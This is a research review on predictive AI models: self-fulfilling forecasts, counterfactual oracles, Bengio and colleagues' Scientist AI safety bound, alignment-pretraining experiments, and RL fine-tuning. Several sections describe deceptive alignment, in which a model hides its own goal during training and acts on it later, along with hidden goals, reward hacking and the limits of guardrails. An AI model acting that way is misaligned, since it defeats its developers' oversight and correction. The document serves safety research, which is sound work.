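Even the two-outcome rule leaves an incentive to pick one future over another, because it favours either the highest or the lowest fixed point when there are several. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits.

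Another approach is to change how the forecaster learns. Developers could publish a forecast, observe what happens, refit the model as if that outcome would have happened anyway, and repeat. Under suitable conditions this process settles at a fixed point, because training never rewards the model for changing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank for which forecasts of a run have fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If the first forecast is 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%, which becomes the next forecast, and later forecasts fall towards 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, the chance is 71.8%, and later forecasts rise towards 90%. The 60% point is unstable because any small departure from it grows.

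So the starting point determines whether this bank is likely to survive. Oesterheld and colleagues think this could still be safer than a system that optimises the choice of fixed point, since the forecasts are accurate and nothing steers towards a particular one. I agree that nothing does, but that would be a poor reason to let a model's starting value determine something important.

### Predictors that predict predictors

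A language model may also have to predict text that depends on its own output or a similar model's. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby calls this reflective prediction and warns that if a model happened to generalise to such inputs in a goal-seeking way, the loss would not correct it. The problem could also arise less visibly, when a prediction slightly influences the person whose behaviour the model is predicting.

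porby lists questions without claiming to have complete answers. One is whether good behaviour on ordinary inputs carries over to reflective ones, or whether there is some natural answer that models tend to settle on. Another is whether limited computation helps. Finding a fixed point may take many rounds of refinement, and a network that does a fixed amount of work per token can't run an unlimited number of them. porby suspects that this would probably not rule out dangerous plans. Developers could also generate trillions of reflective examples in which the answer is always a simple, harmless fixed point, and test whether the habit generalises. Or they could restrict a predictor to areas such as formal proofs, where it never has to model another predictor, but porby calls this "a pretty big bullet to bite" because reflection appears in so many tasks.

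Hubinger and colleagues explain why the training data don't settle whether a model will take the influence of its own predictions into account. The model's predictions never influenced the text it trained on, so training didn't reward it for considering that influence. But the data also contain no case in which its prediction should have affected the outcome and didn't, so training didn't reward it for ignoring its influence either. The training text includes many people's reasoning about how forecasts affect markets and elections, and the model might apply this reasoning to its own predictions.

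Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts share prices for people who trade on its predictions. A forecast of a fall could cause a sell-off and so come true. Traders might sell even if they would all prefer the price to rise, because anyone who expects a fall is better off selling. Hubinger and colleagues fear that a model that searched for the predictions most likely to come true would favour very predictable worlds, and they point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. They argue that a model could do this, but they don't present evidence that any existing model does.

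In the simplest reflective case, a model recognises its own text in the prompt and predicts what it would write next. Whatever it writes is then a correct prediction. Hubinger and colleagues are less worried about this case, because such a model would be useless and developers would have a commercial reason to fix it.

### Predicting text by other AI systems

The author a model predicts may also be a different AI. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an essay on the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When they put the question of authorship at the top instead, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have inferred from its own prose that a machine had written it, although fine-tuning could also have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

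An idealised predictor should infer from the evidence whether an AI wrote a text, and it will more often conclude that one did as AI systems write more of the web. This adds to the risk that it will write as a malign AI would. The risk exists even if there is no such AI, as long as the model gives some probability to one having written the text. Even a model of ordinary ability could do harm this way, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence.

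Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking a predictor for text from the future is fairly safe if dangerous AI is unlikely in that future, but that if dangerous AI is likely, the predictor will tend to reproduce it. They conclude that, without careful prompting, the method is safe mainly in worlds that would have been safe without it.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle as a way to remove the incentive. A random device occasionally hides the forecast from everyone, and the system receives a score only then. Since nobody has read the scored forecasts, the system can't improve its score by influencing readers. Its best policy is to report what would happen if the forecast stayed hidden.

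The drawback is that the system predicts what would happen without a forecast, while people need to know what will happen after they read one. Suppose a run is 60% likely without a forecast, and published forecasts have the effects described in the first example. The system correctly reports 60%, customers see a figure above 50%, and the chance of a run rises to 90%. Feedback is also scarce. If the system hides one forecast in a hundred, the other 99 can't be used for training, and nobody can use the hidden one at the time.

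Hubinger and colleagues consider giving a language model a prompt that describes a world where people committed to ignore its output if a random number came up a certain way, and the number did come up that way. They are pessimistic about this. The model may assign a higher probability to a deceptive AI having tampered with the number than to people having ignored a powerful predictor. Other predictors may also anticipate the model's output and act on it, even if no person reads it. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt would probably have to describe a world with no powerful AI.

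### Training on fixed data only

A fixed dataset prevents the kind of selection that favoured bank runs, because the outcomes are already settled and no prediction can reduce its loss by changing them. The drawback of this safeguard is that developers can't train on how the model's forecasts turn out. It also only removes the reward for manipulation, and doesn't determine what the model will predict when someone later asks about an event that depends on its answer.

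Hubinger and colleagues also suggest restricting the questions to the past, which a prediction can't affect. Developers then have to leave recent data out of training or ask about a past that differs from the one described in the model's training data. The model's own existence is also evidence about later events, so it might predict a past that leads to its creation and still end up predicting itself.

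The training data are fixed only for a single model, because the next model's training set will include web text written in response to the first one's predictions. A developer who collects new text every year is in effect doing repeated refitting, only slowly. The fixed point that the models approach can depend on where they started.

### Treating publication as an intervention

Bengio and colleagues separate the prediction from the act of publishing it. Their predictor has to answer questions of the form

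Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q)),

meaning the probability of y, given x, if someone sets the published forecast to q. The "do" marks an intervention. Learning that a forecaster published 90% would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble, but setting the forecast to 90% tells the predictor nothing about the bank's past and changes only what follows.

In the first bank example, the predictor would answer 10% for every q up to 50% and 90% for every q above 50%. Each question has one correct answer, so the loss can determine every answer, leaving none to a hidden preference. Ordinary software around the predictor then looks for values of q that match the predictor's answer. It finds 10% and 90%, and chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect.

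There may also be no such value. Suppose the chance of a run is 80%, but a forecast above 50% prompts the central bank to step in, which lowers the chance to 20%. Every forecast is then wrong, and even the best, a figure near 50%, is off by about 30 points. Bengio and colleagues would have the software publish the forecast with approximately the smallest error.

This seems to me the best of the three answers, because it makes a hidden choice explicit. But whoever writes the rule for choosing 10% over 90% is still deciding whether the bank probably survives, and most cases will be less clear than this one. The predictor also needs evidence about how people react to its forecasts, which existing text doesn't provide. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and adding the results to the data. They have not shown that what a predictor learns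 from these would carry over to a financial panic.

### Does text about AI change how AI behaves?

Forecasts about AI can affect their subject more directly, because developers train models on them. If much of the web describes AI systems as deceptive, a model prompted to write as an AI assistant may predict deception. An idealised predictor would do the same, since its training data are its only evidence about what AI assistants do.

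Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their training text about AI. For one model they filtered out most of that text, along with stories about sinister non-human minds, which removed about 9% of the data. For two others they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well (for one model) or badly (for the other) in high-stakes situations. They told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it two sets of questions. Each question described a situation with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what the AI's developers intend. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

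| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, situations covered | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of good examples was large and carried over to new situations, while the harm from bad ones was small and did not carry over, even though Tice and colleagues had written an average of 2,780 such documents for each question in the first set. The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models worse. But the baseline model scored close to the 50% that guessing would give, so it had little preference either way, and the cost of training limited them to one run per condition.

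The differences shrank after fine-tuning but did not disappear. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the baseline, which a simple self-fulfilling prophecy doesn't explain.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment that gave earlier evidence for an effect of this kind. Documents stating that language models exploit flaws in their scoring made models do so more often, and documents stating the opposite made them do so less.

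In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger reasoning model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on as many about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then had reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, without safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On more realistic conversations, neither of the first two models did consistently better than the other, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, all three had about the same average scores. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to a model.

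These results are compatible with those of Tice and colleagues, who mostly asked base models short questions close to the added documents. But they make it doubtful that such documents are enough to change how a heavily trained agent acts.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for where the effect breaks down. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about fictional dispatchers who follow a charter of rules to choose crews for trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

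In another test, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The gain was smaller when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed those two rules in action with general descriptions of dispatchers obeying them. A Bayesian predictor might show a similar pattern, since a record of what an assistant did in the same situation is usually stronger evidence about its next action than an essay about its principles.

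## Could predictive training produce a model with goals of its own?

The documents in these experiments changed how a model writes an AI character. A goal belonging to the model itself would be a different problem, because it would bias the model's predictions whatever character the prompt called for.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues described how training could produce a model with a goal of its own. Training might settle on a network that contains a mesa-optimiser, which compares possible outputs by some internal standard and chooses the best. Training would keep that standard because it led to good outputs on the training data, but the standard might not lead to good outputs on other inputs.

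The mildest form is goal misgeneralisation, in which a network learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but not elsewhere. For example, one predictor might aim at "whatever these websites publish" and another at "whatever is in the training set". They would agree on every training example, but the second goal has no clear meaning once training is over. The more dangerous form is deceptive alignment, in which the network has a goal unrelated to prediction and understands that it is in training. It predicts well so that training won't change the goal, then acts on the goal later, when it is likely to succeed.

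### Prediction as a simple goal

Hubinger and colleagues returned to this question for language models in 2023. They set aside four of the nine internal structures on their list, such as the loose collection of heuristics, because they doubt these could reach human-level ability. The other five differ in what the network keeps track of, which they call its camera, and in how it turns that into an output.

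| Structure | What it tracks | What it outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent minimising its loss | The contents of the training set, assuming it is in training | Whatever gives the lowest loss |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | Prompts and correct continuations over a long period | Whatever gives the best total, even if some predictions are bad |
| Deceptive agent | Its own objective, such as the number of paperclips in the world | Whatever advances that objective |
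| General inductor | Every computable process that might produce its data | The average prediction, weighted by Bayes' rule |
| Predictive model of the world | A fixed physical source, such as certain websites from 2015 to 2022 | What that source will probably show next |

All five need a detailed model of the world to predict well, so Hubinger and colleagues compare how much information each needs on top of that. If developers wanted a network to satisfy human preferences, the intended goal would take many bits to specify. A deceptive agent could have a much shorter goal and use its model of the world to work out what its trainers wanted. A training process that favours simple networks would then favour deception. But "predict the next token" is about as short as a goal can be, so the deceptive agent's advantage mostly disappears when the intended goal is prediction.

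Suppose that each extra bit halved a network's chances, as in Solomonoff's prior. If the intended goal needed 300 bits more than the simplest harmful one, training would practically never find it. With a difference of five bits, the odds against it would be 32 to 1, and with no difference they would be even. The argument therefore removes one reason to expect deception but doesn't by itself make deception unlikely.

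The camera complicates the comparison because a predictor needs a rule for extending its data source to new situations, such as a prompt about a world with no people left to collect data. The simplest rule may be the general inductor's, but then Christiano's argument about beings inside simulated universes would apply to the predictor. Restricting the camera to physical sources avoids this problem but adds bits to the predictor's description. A deceptive agent doesn't need those bits, because it can work out while running which rule would serve it best, though it does need a camera for its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues don't know which description would be shorter. They suggest collecting the training data as simply as possible to shorten the honest predictor's description.

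They also point out that deceptive alignment requires a network to understand its own situation, which helps only a little in predicting text. Jacob Pfau, a commenter, replied that this understanding should help more as developers filter their data more heavily, since the filtering becomes part of what the model has to predict. Hubinger agreed that it helps somewhat, for instance in predicting text by other AI systems, but maintained that it matters less than in reinforcement learning.

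Deception also requires caring about the future, which next-token prediction does not directly reward. But people plan for the long term, so a network that predicts them well probably contains machinery for such planning. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could repurpose this machinery, especially once developers add reinforcement learning.

### What a hidden goal would cost

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* contrasts predictive training with reinforcement learning, which may reward a system only after a long series of actions, leaving it free to reach the reward in unexpected ways. Predictive training scores every token separately, so porby expects it to remove a harmful goal that develops gradually. A goal that appeared suddenly would survive only if the model gained, at the same time, the understanding and ability to protect it from further training, and porby calls this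 "an extremely small target".

The model gets this feedback on every token in the training data, but it may get very little in the contexts that matter in use. A bias that appears only in contexts that make up a millionth of the data barely raises the training loss, and one that appears only outside the data doesn't raise it at all. For example, a goal might affect the output only when a prompt mentions events after the end of the training data. Early versions of that goal would never have raised the training loss, so porby's argument about gradual development wouldn't apply.

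Small biases also add little to the loss when they occur everywhere. If the correct probability of a word is 60% and the model gives it 70%, the excess loss is 0.033 bits. If the model gives it 61%, the excess is only 0.0003 bits, about a hundredth as much for a tenth of the bias. Over 1,000 such choices, a bias of one percentage point would produce ten more of the favoured words on average and add 0.3 bits to the total loss on the text.

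Even if the bias would barely raise the loss, that doesn't explain why training would create it. The machinery for pursuing a goal takes up capacity that the network could use for prediction, and gradient descent has to build it from something that lowered the loss. porby gives an example in which the lack of feedback makes a predictor safer. An agent trained by reinforcement learning behaves well when people are watching and badly when they aren't, and developers train a predictor only on the agent's good behaviour. The predictor has no examples of the bad behaviour to copy, so porby expects that in unwatched situations it will usually produce something else, perhaps nonsense.

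The disagreement is therefore about what networks do where the loss doesn't constrain them. porby expects ordinary errors there that don't consistently favour any goal. Hubinger and colleagues think a network could also use its planning machinery to pursue a goal of its own. Researchers can't determine from the loss which view is right, so they have to study how networks compute their predictions.

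### How later tokens shape earlier computation

As a transformer processes each token, it stores vectors that it can use through attention when processing later tokens. During training, an error at token 50 leads to changes in the computation at token 20 if that computation supplied information used in the prediction. So the network can learn to compute things at token 20 that help with later predictions but not with predicting token 21.

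Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a network's computation at one token could help it predict later ones. In pre-caching, the network computes something now because it will be needed for later tokens. In breadcrumbs, the network computes only what helps with the present token, and the results happen to be useful for later ones. To measure pre-caching, they trained "myopic" networks, in which an error at one token could not change the computation at earlier ones.

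The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. At each step the network receives a random number. On most steps it only has to repeat the number, but on some it has to apply a rapidly oscillating sine function to each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. A two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each step and store it. When 30% of the steps required the sum, the ordinary network's loss was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given 1.26. Even when only 1% of the steps required the sum, ordinary training produced a network that prepared for those steps.

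On real text, preparation mattered much less. An ordinary network with GPT-2's architecture reached a loss of 3.28 (in natural units, each about 1.44 bits), a myopic one reached 3.40, and one that could not use earlier tokens at all reached only 5.33. Wu and colleagues also trained a network that read the ordinary network's stored vectors but was trained only to make the current prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later predictions raises the ordinary network's loss on current ones by about 0.02. The benefit of pre-caching grew with size in the Pythia models, tested up to 2.8 billion parameters.

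*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, where ordinary networks had a loss of 2.53 and myopic ones 3.29. The myopic networks learned grammatical categories about as well, so the gap came from something other than simple syntax. In Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the features that helped most in predicting later tokens, up to five places ahead, tended to help predict the next token too. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs in that model.

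They also identify a third source of apparent foresight. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so if it learns to compute something where that is useful, it will often compute it elsewhere too. This helps explain why the networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello still learn, though less reliably, the squares that don't affect the next legal move. Those squares get no direct training signal at that point, but they matter at other points in the game.

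Training rewards a transformer for helping its own later predictions, but only through the vectors it stores. Changing its output probabilities can't make later text easier to predict, because the training text is fixed. Pre-caching can make a present prediction slightly less accurate by using up capacity, but the loss doesn't favour errors that would make later text easier to predict. If the model is instead trained on text it has sampled itself, its output probabilities can affect how predictable the later text is.

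### Planned rhymes

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a case of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It had represented the word "rabbit" internally before it began the second line. When the researchers altered that representation, the model changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

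Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use this result to define planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They require an internal representation of a future word to cause the model both to output that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). Being able to read the future word from the network's activity isn't enough, because future numbers could also be read from the activity of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 without planning.

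Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to represent the noun in advance to choose "an" over "a". They traced circuits in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the internal features for the upcoming noun made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and strengthening those features fivefold corrected many of the failures.

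The evidence for longer plans was weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a proper rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger models switch to a different rhyme by changing features at the end of the first line. But the words in between didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words had. These models had also been instruction-tuned, so they were not pure predictors.

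Other measurements also suggest that planning depends on a model's size and task. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used classifiers to predict upcoming words from a model's internal activity. In couplets, the classifiers did better at the line break than at the first word after it, and in Gemma 3 this gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Among the Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, only the largest showed a clear gap. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths carried much more information about later steps.

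None of this amounts to a goal of the model's own. People who write couplets often choose the rhyme first, so a good predictor of couplets should do something similar. The plan for "rabbit" is specific to that poem, and a different first line would call for a different plan. But the rhyme results show that networks can hold an aim and choose words to reach it, and Hubinger and colleagues fear that training could repurpose this ability. Hanna and Ameisen think that planning emerges late partly because predictive training puts little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to prepare for "accountant", the training text still supplies the "an" before it.

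### Designing a predictor without a stake in the outcome

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues derive a bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor from how they would train the Scientist AI, beginning with the data.

Contextualisation, the relabelling step, turns most text into statements of the form "this author wrote X on this date". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proved results count as facts. A second component, the Explainer, then proposes unobserved statements that would explain the text, and it must always include "X is true" as a candidate. If a thousand independent sources report that a compound melts at 80°C, one fact about the compound explains all the reports, whereas a predictor that considered only people's statements would have to explain each report separately. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect facts to explain much of the text, and they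 expect the predictor to learn to treat "X is true" differently from "people write X". They present this as an assumption to test experimentally.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from the prior and the relabelled data. Training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that the training signal can't depend on the effects of the predictions. Developers would break this rule if they kept whichever version of the predictor led to the fewest bank runs, even if they meant well. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its predictions.

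Bengio and colleagues define the rule precisely by swapping possible futures that have the same past and were equally probable in advance. Training must treat two predictors alike if they differ only by such a swap. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and a published forecast affects the odds of each move. The swap exchanges up and down. A predictor that is unchanged by the swap can't push the number towards 10 from both sides, because it would also have to push it towards −10. It could still push the number towards 0, which the swap leaves in place, so the rule protects only against goals that some such swap would change.

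The last component is a guardrail. Before releasing a prediction, the surrounding software uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the odds of a harm the developers have specified. If the increase is too large, the software withholds the prediction. A predictor usually has to underestimate the danger repeatedly to cause the harm.

### The safety bound

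Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.1% if the system never answers and 1% if it does. Answering multiplies the odds by about ten, which raises the natural log-odds by about 2.3, so the predictor is dangerous if the limit is 1.

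They then sort all possible predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with roughly the same training loss. Within each band, some share of the predictors would be dangerous if developers chose networks by setting the parameters at random, as they do before training starts. R_shell is the largest of these shares. C_bad is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band. The theorem states that at every step of training,

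P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The table works through an invented example with a C_bad of 1,000.

| Loss band | Dangerous share at random | Highest share after training | Chance that training is in this band |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High loss | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0% |
| Middle | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 10% |
| Low loss | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

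R_shell is one in 100 million, so the bound is 1,000 times that, or one in 100,000. Adding up the bands gives a slightly lower figure,

0.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ = 9.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The proof is this same sum for any number of bands. Training can move predictors from high loss to low loss without weakening the bound, but it does weaken the bound if it concentrates on the dangerous predictors within a band. If C_bad were 100 million in this example, the bound would be 100% and therefore uninformative.

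### Are the two factors small?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires many errors that work together. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical turns for each, so the guardrail would have to miss the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

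They also give a geometric version of the argument, which represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each independent way of being wrong. If the space has 1,000 dimensions and the harm depends on 10 of them, an arrow pointing in a random direction will have, on average, 1% of its squared length in those 10. By their formula, the chance that it has at least half there is below 10^(−350).

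But a network's errors are not independent, because the same parameters produce all of them. A predictor that had failed to learn that gradual manipulation is harmful would make all 10,000 errors for that one reason. If one predictor in a million in some band had this failure, R_shell would be at least one in a million, regardless of the result calculated for independent errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rarity can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that are common within a band, and they write that the theorem itself doesn't assume independence.

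R_shell is also very hard to measure. A network with random parameters practically never predicts well, so researchers can't sample the low-loss bands by drawing random networks. These bands matter most, because developers will use a predictor with a low loss.

Bengio and colleagues assume that C_bad is finite and argue informally that it is small, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favours harm. Any concentration on dangerous predictors would have to come from an accidental link with something training does respond to, such as the size of the gradients. This is plausible, but the absence of a reward for harm doesn't rule out such a link. If planning machinery lowered the loss and also made harmful goals more likely, training would favour both.

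Errors on rare inputs may add little to the training loss. One proposed way to limit them is to require that questions about harm make up a minimum share of that loss. If the share is 5%, an average error of one bit on those questions adds 0.05 bits to the total, which developers could notice. A bias confined to a small part of that 5% would still be hard to see.

A simpler result doesn't need the assumption about C_bad. If training brings the predictor ever closer to the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, then the predictor becomes safe in the limit. The theorem adds a guarantee for the imperfect predictor before it reaches that limit.

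### What the bound leaves out

Both results measure danger by the posterior's own probabilities. If the data contain no hint that a compound is toxic, the posterior will assign a low probability of harm to a recipe for it, the guardrail will release the recipe, and the predictor will not count as dangerous under the theorem. The same applies if malign hypotheses of the kind Christiano described have distorted the posterior. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior that assigns high probability to a malicious agent will also predict the harm the agent causes, which would lead the guardrail to withhold the output. That works only if the posterior gives high probability to the agent being malicious before the agent acts.

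They also exclude deliberate misuse, isolated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, hostile prompts, agents built on top of the predictor, and interactions between several predictors. They separately assume that many releases, each acceptable alone, don't add up to an unacceptable risk. If each of 100 releases raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, the total increase could reach 5, which would multiply the odds by about 150.

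The paper also answers several objections, including that a hidden optimiser could survive inside the network while giving honest-looking explanations. Bengio and colleagues reply that its influence would have to appear either in the Explainer's stated reasons, which people can read, or in a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which the bound covers. They concede that a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words. The bound doesn't require anyone to uncover these beliefs, but the argument then depends entirely on C_bad and R_shell.

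Another objection is that a system that only predicts will lose out to systems that act. Proponents of predictors would put any search, experiments or tool use into ordinary software that consults the predictor, so that people can inspect the goals. A commenter on porby's post made the related point that agents are more useful because they work without people approving every step, so developers will face pressure to turn predictors into agents. Bounds and guardrails do not remove that pressure.

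### One network or several

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's proposed safeguard for imitation learning takes a different approach to the same problem, by asking a person when its hypotheses disagree. No particular model has to be safe, as long as the true hypothesis is among those the safeguard keeps.

Deep learning normally produces one network, not a weighted list of alternatives. Developers could train several, but they would need some reason to think that at least one was honest in the given situation. If 1% of training runs produced a dangerous network, and the runs were independent, the chance that ten runs all did so would be one in 10^20. If the architecture and data biased every run towards the same harmful error, ten networks would be no safer than one. Bengio and colleagues' C_bad measures this kind of bias, so a consensus of networks and the Scientist AI bound can fail in the same way.

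One clear advantage of the consensus method is that disagreements show up while the system is in use. Developers can't use the Scientist AI bound to detect problems in the network they actually have.

### Testing for a model-level goal

porby proposes looking for goals directly in a model's predictions. The simplest test takes a large set of real texts, cuts each in half and has the model write a new second half. A program then scores the original and generated endings by how well they serve some goal, such as keeping an AI system switched on. If the generated endings score consistently higher or lower, the model may have a bias related to that goal. A difference could also come from ordinary errors, so porby would compare the results for many goals and look for any that stand out.

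Making later text easier to predict is an obvious candidate for a goal that predictive training could produce. A model with that goal would tend to write text more predictable than human writing. Cao and colleagues found the opposite in base models, whose uncertainty about their own text kept rising as they wrote. They were studying drift, not goals, but their result counts against a strong preference for predictable text in those models. Accumulating errors also raise uncertainty, so they could hide a weak preference.

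Sampling whole texts discards information, because the model outputs a probability for every possible token. porby suggests a second test that uses a separate network to estimate how much each possible next token would advance a given goal. If the model gives too much probability to tokens that advance the goal and too little to the others, this is evidence of a bias towards that goal. The test requires the correct probabilities, which nobody has for human text. Researchers have them for artificial data, like the hidden mappings and coin tosses in earlier experiments, so they could run the test on that data first.

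No list of goals can be complete, so porby also considers training a detector on the outputs of predictors prompted to pursue many known goals. The detector might learn to recognise signs of any goal, though it could miss one unlike its examples. Hanna and Ameisen suggest looking inside the network instead. Their method traces which internal features led to a particular word, and they think researchers could extend it to broader actions, such as a refusal or a suggestion. A hidden goal might affect such an action without depending on any single word.

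Other experiments would try to create the problem on purpose. porby suggests using reinforcement learning to give a network a strong goal, then switching to purely predictive training to see whether the goal fades. Researchers could also compare ordinary transformers with designs that encourage internal search, or try to build any network, however contrived, that protects a goal from training. porby expected these experiments to find nothing in small models, but they would still be worth running because a positive result in an existing predictor would be a serious warning.

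A negative result would be much less informative, because the tests need very large samples to find the biases that raise a model's loss least. Suppose 10% of human endings favour some goal, compared with 10.1% of the model's. Researchers would need about 720,000 human endings and as many model endings before the difference was twice its standard error. A bias confined to rare contexts might not appear in the sample at all.

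The test that Bengio and colleagues propose for their bound has the same limitation. Researchers would train many predictors, group them by loss and look for dangerous ones in each group. Finding several would refute the claim that they are rare, but if 1,000 independent runs produced none, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that training produces a dangerous predictor less than about 0.3% of the time. That limit is 300 times the bound in the invented example.

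## What happens to a predictor when it is fine-tuned?

Few people use a pure predictor. A base model continues a question with whatever text tends to follow it, which may be another question, so developers fine-tune it before they release it. Supervised fine-tuning, one part of this process, is still prediction. People write good answers and the model trains on them with the usual log loss, so there is a correct distribution to learn, though a narrower one.

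Reinforcement learning replaces the predictive loss with a reward. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, or a second network (a reward model) trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A goal that biases the model's probabilities now counts as an error only if it lowers the reward, so porby's argument that training would remove such a goal doesn't apply.

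### Reward with a KL penalty

Let π(x) be the probability that the model writes the text x, and r(x) the reward for it. If training only maximises the average reward, the best model always writes the one text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from the base model π₀, by maximising

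average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β is the price of each unit of divergence. The units here are nats, each about 1.44 bits.

To find the best π, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward, the objective becomes

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

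The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it also justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian calculations.

The exponential can make a rare output common. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.1%, and its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer, then with β = 0.1 its odds grow by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. This raises its probability to 96%. With β = 0.2 the probability would reach only 13%, and with β = 1 only 0.27%. Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a text with zero probability under the base model stays at zero.

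Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior and exp(r/β) measures how well each text fits the new evidence. For example, suppose r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a rater approves of x. If β = 1, π*(x) is the probability of x given that a rater approved it, and if β = 0.1, it is the probability given that ten independent raters all approved it. On this reading, a perfectly fine-tuned model is still an idealised predictor, but it predicts approved text.

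Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways real training can miss this ideal. First, the target distribution may be wrong, because a reward model only roughly captures what people want. In two well-known projects, annotators agreed with each other on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Second, training may fail to reach the target. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the base. At the same distance, the penalty yields a higher measured reward but no more of what the reward was supposed to measure.

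### Why fine-tuning harms calibration

In the best-known example, from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, fine-tuning clearly worsened the model's calibration on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, as porby notes in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* still described this as the usual pattern in 2026. Training on log loss corrects simple miscalibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues argued in 2025, but training on a reward does not necessarily correct it.

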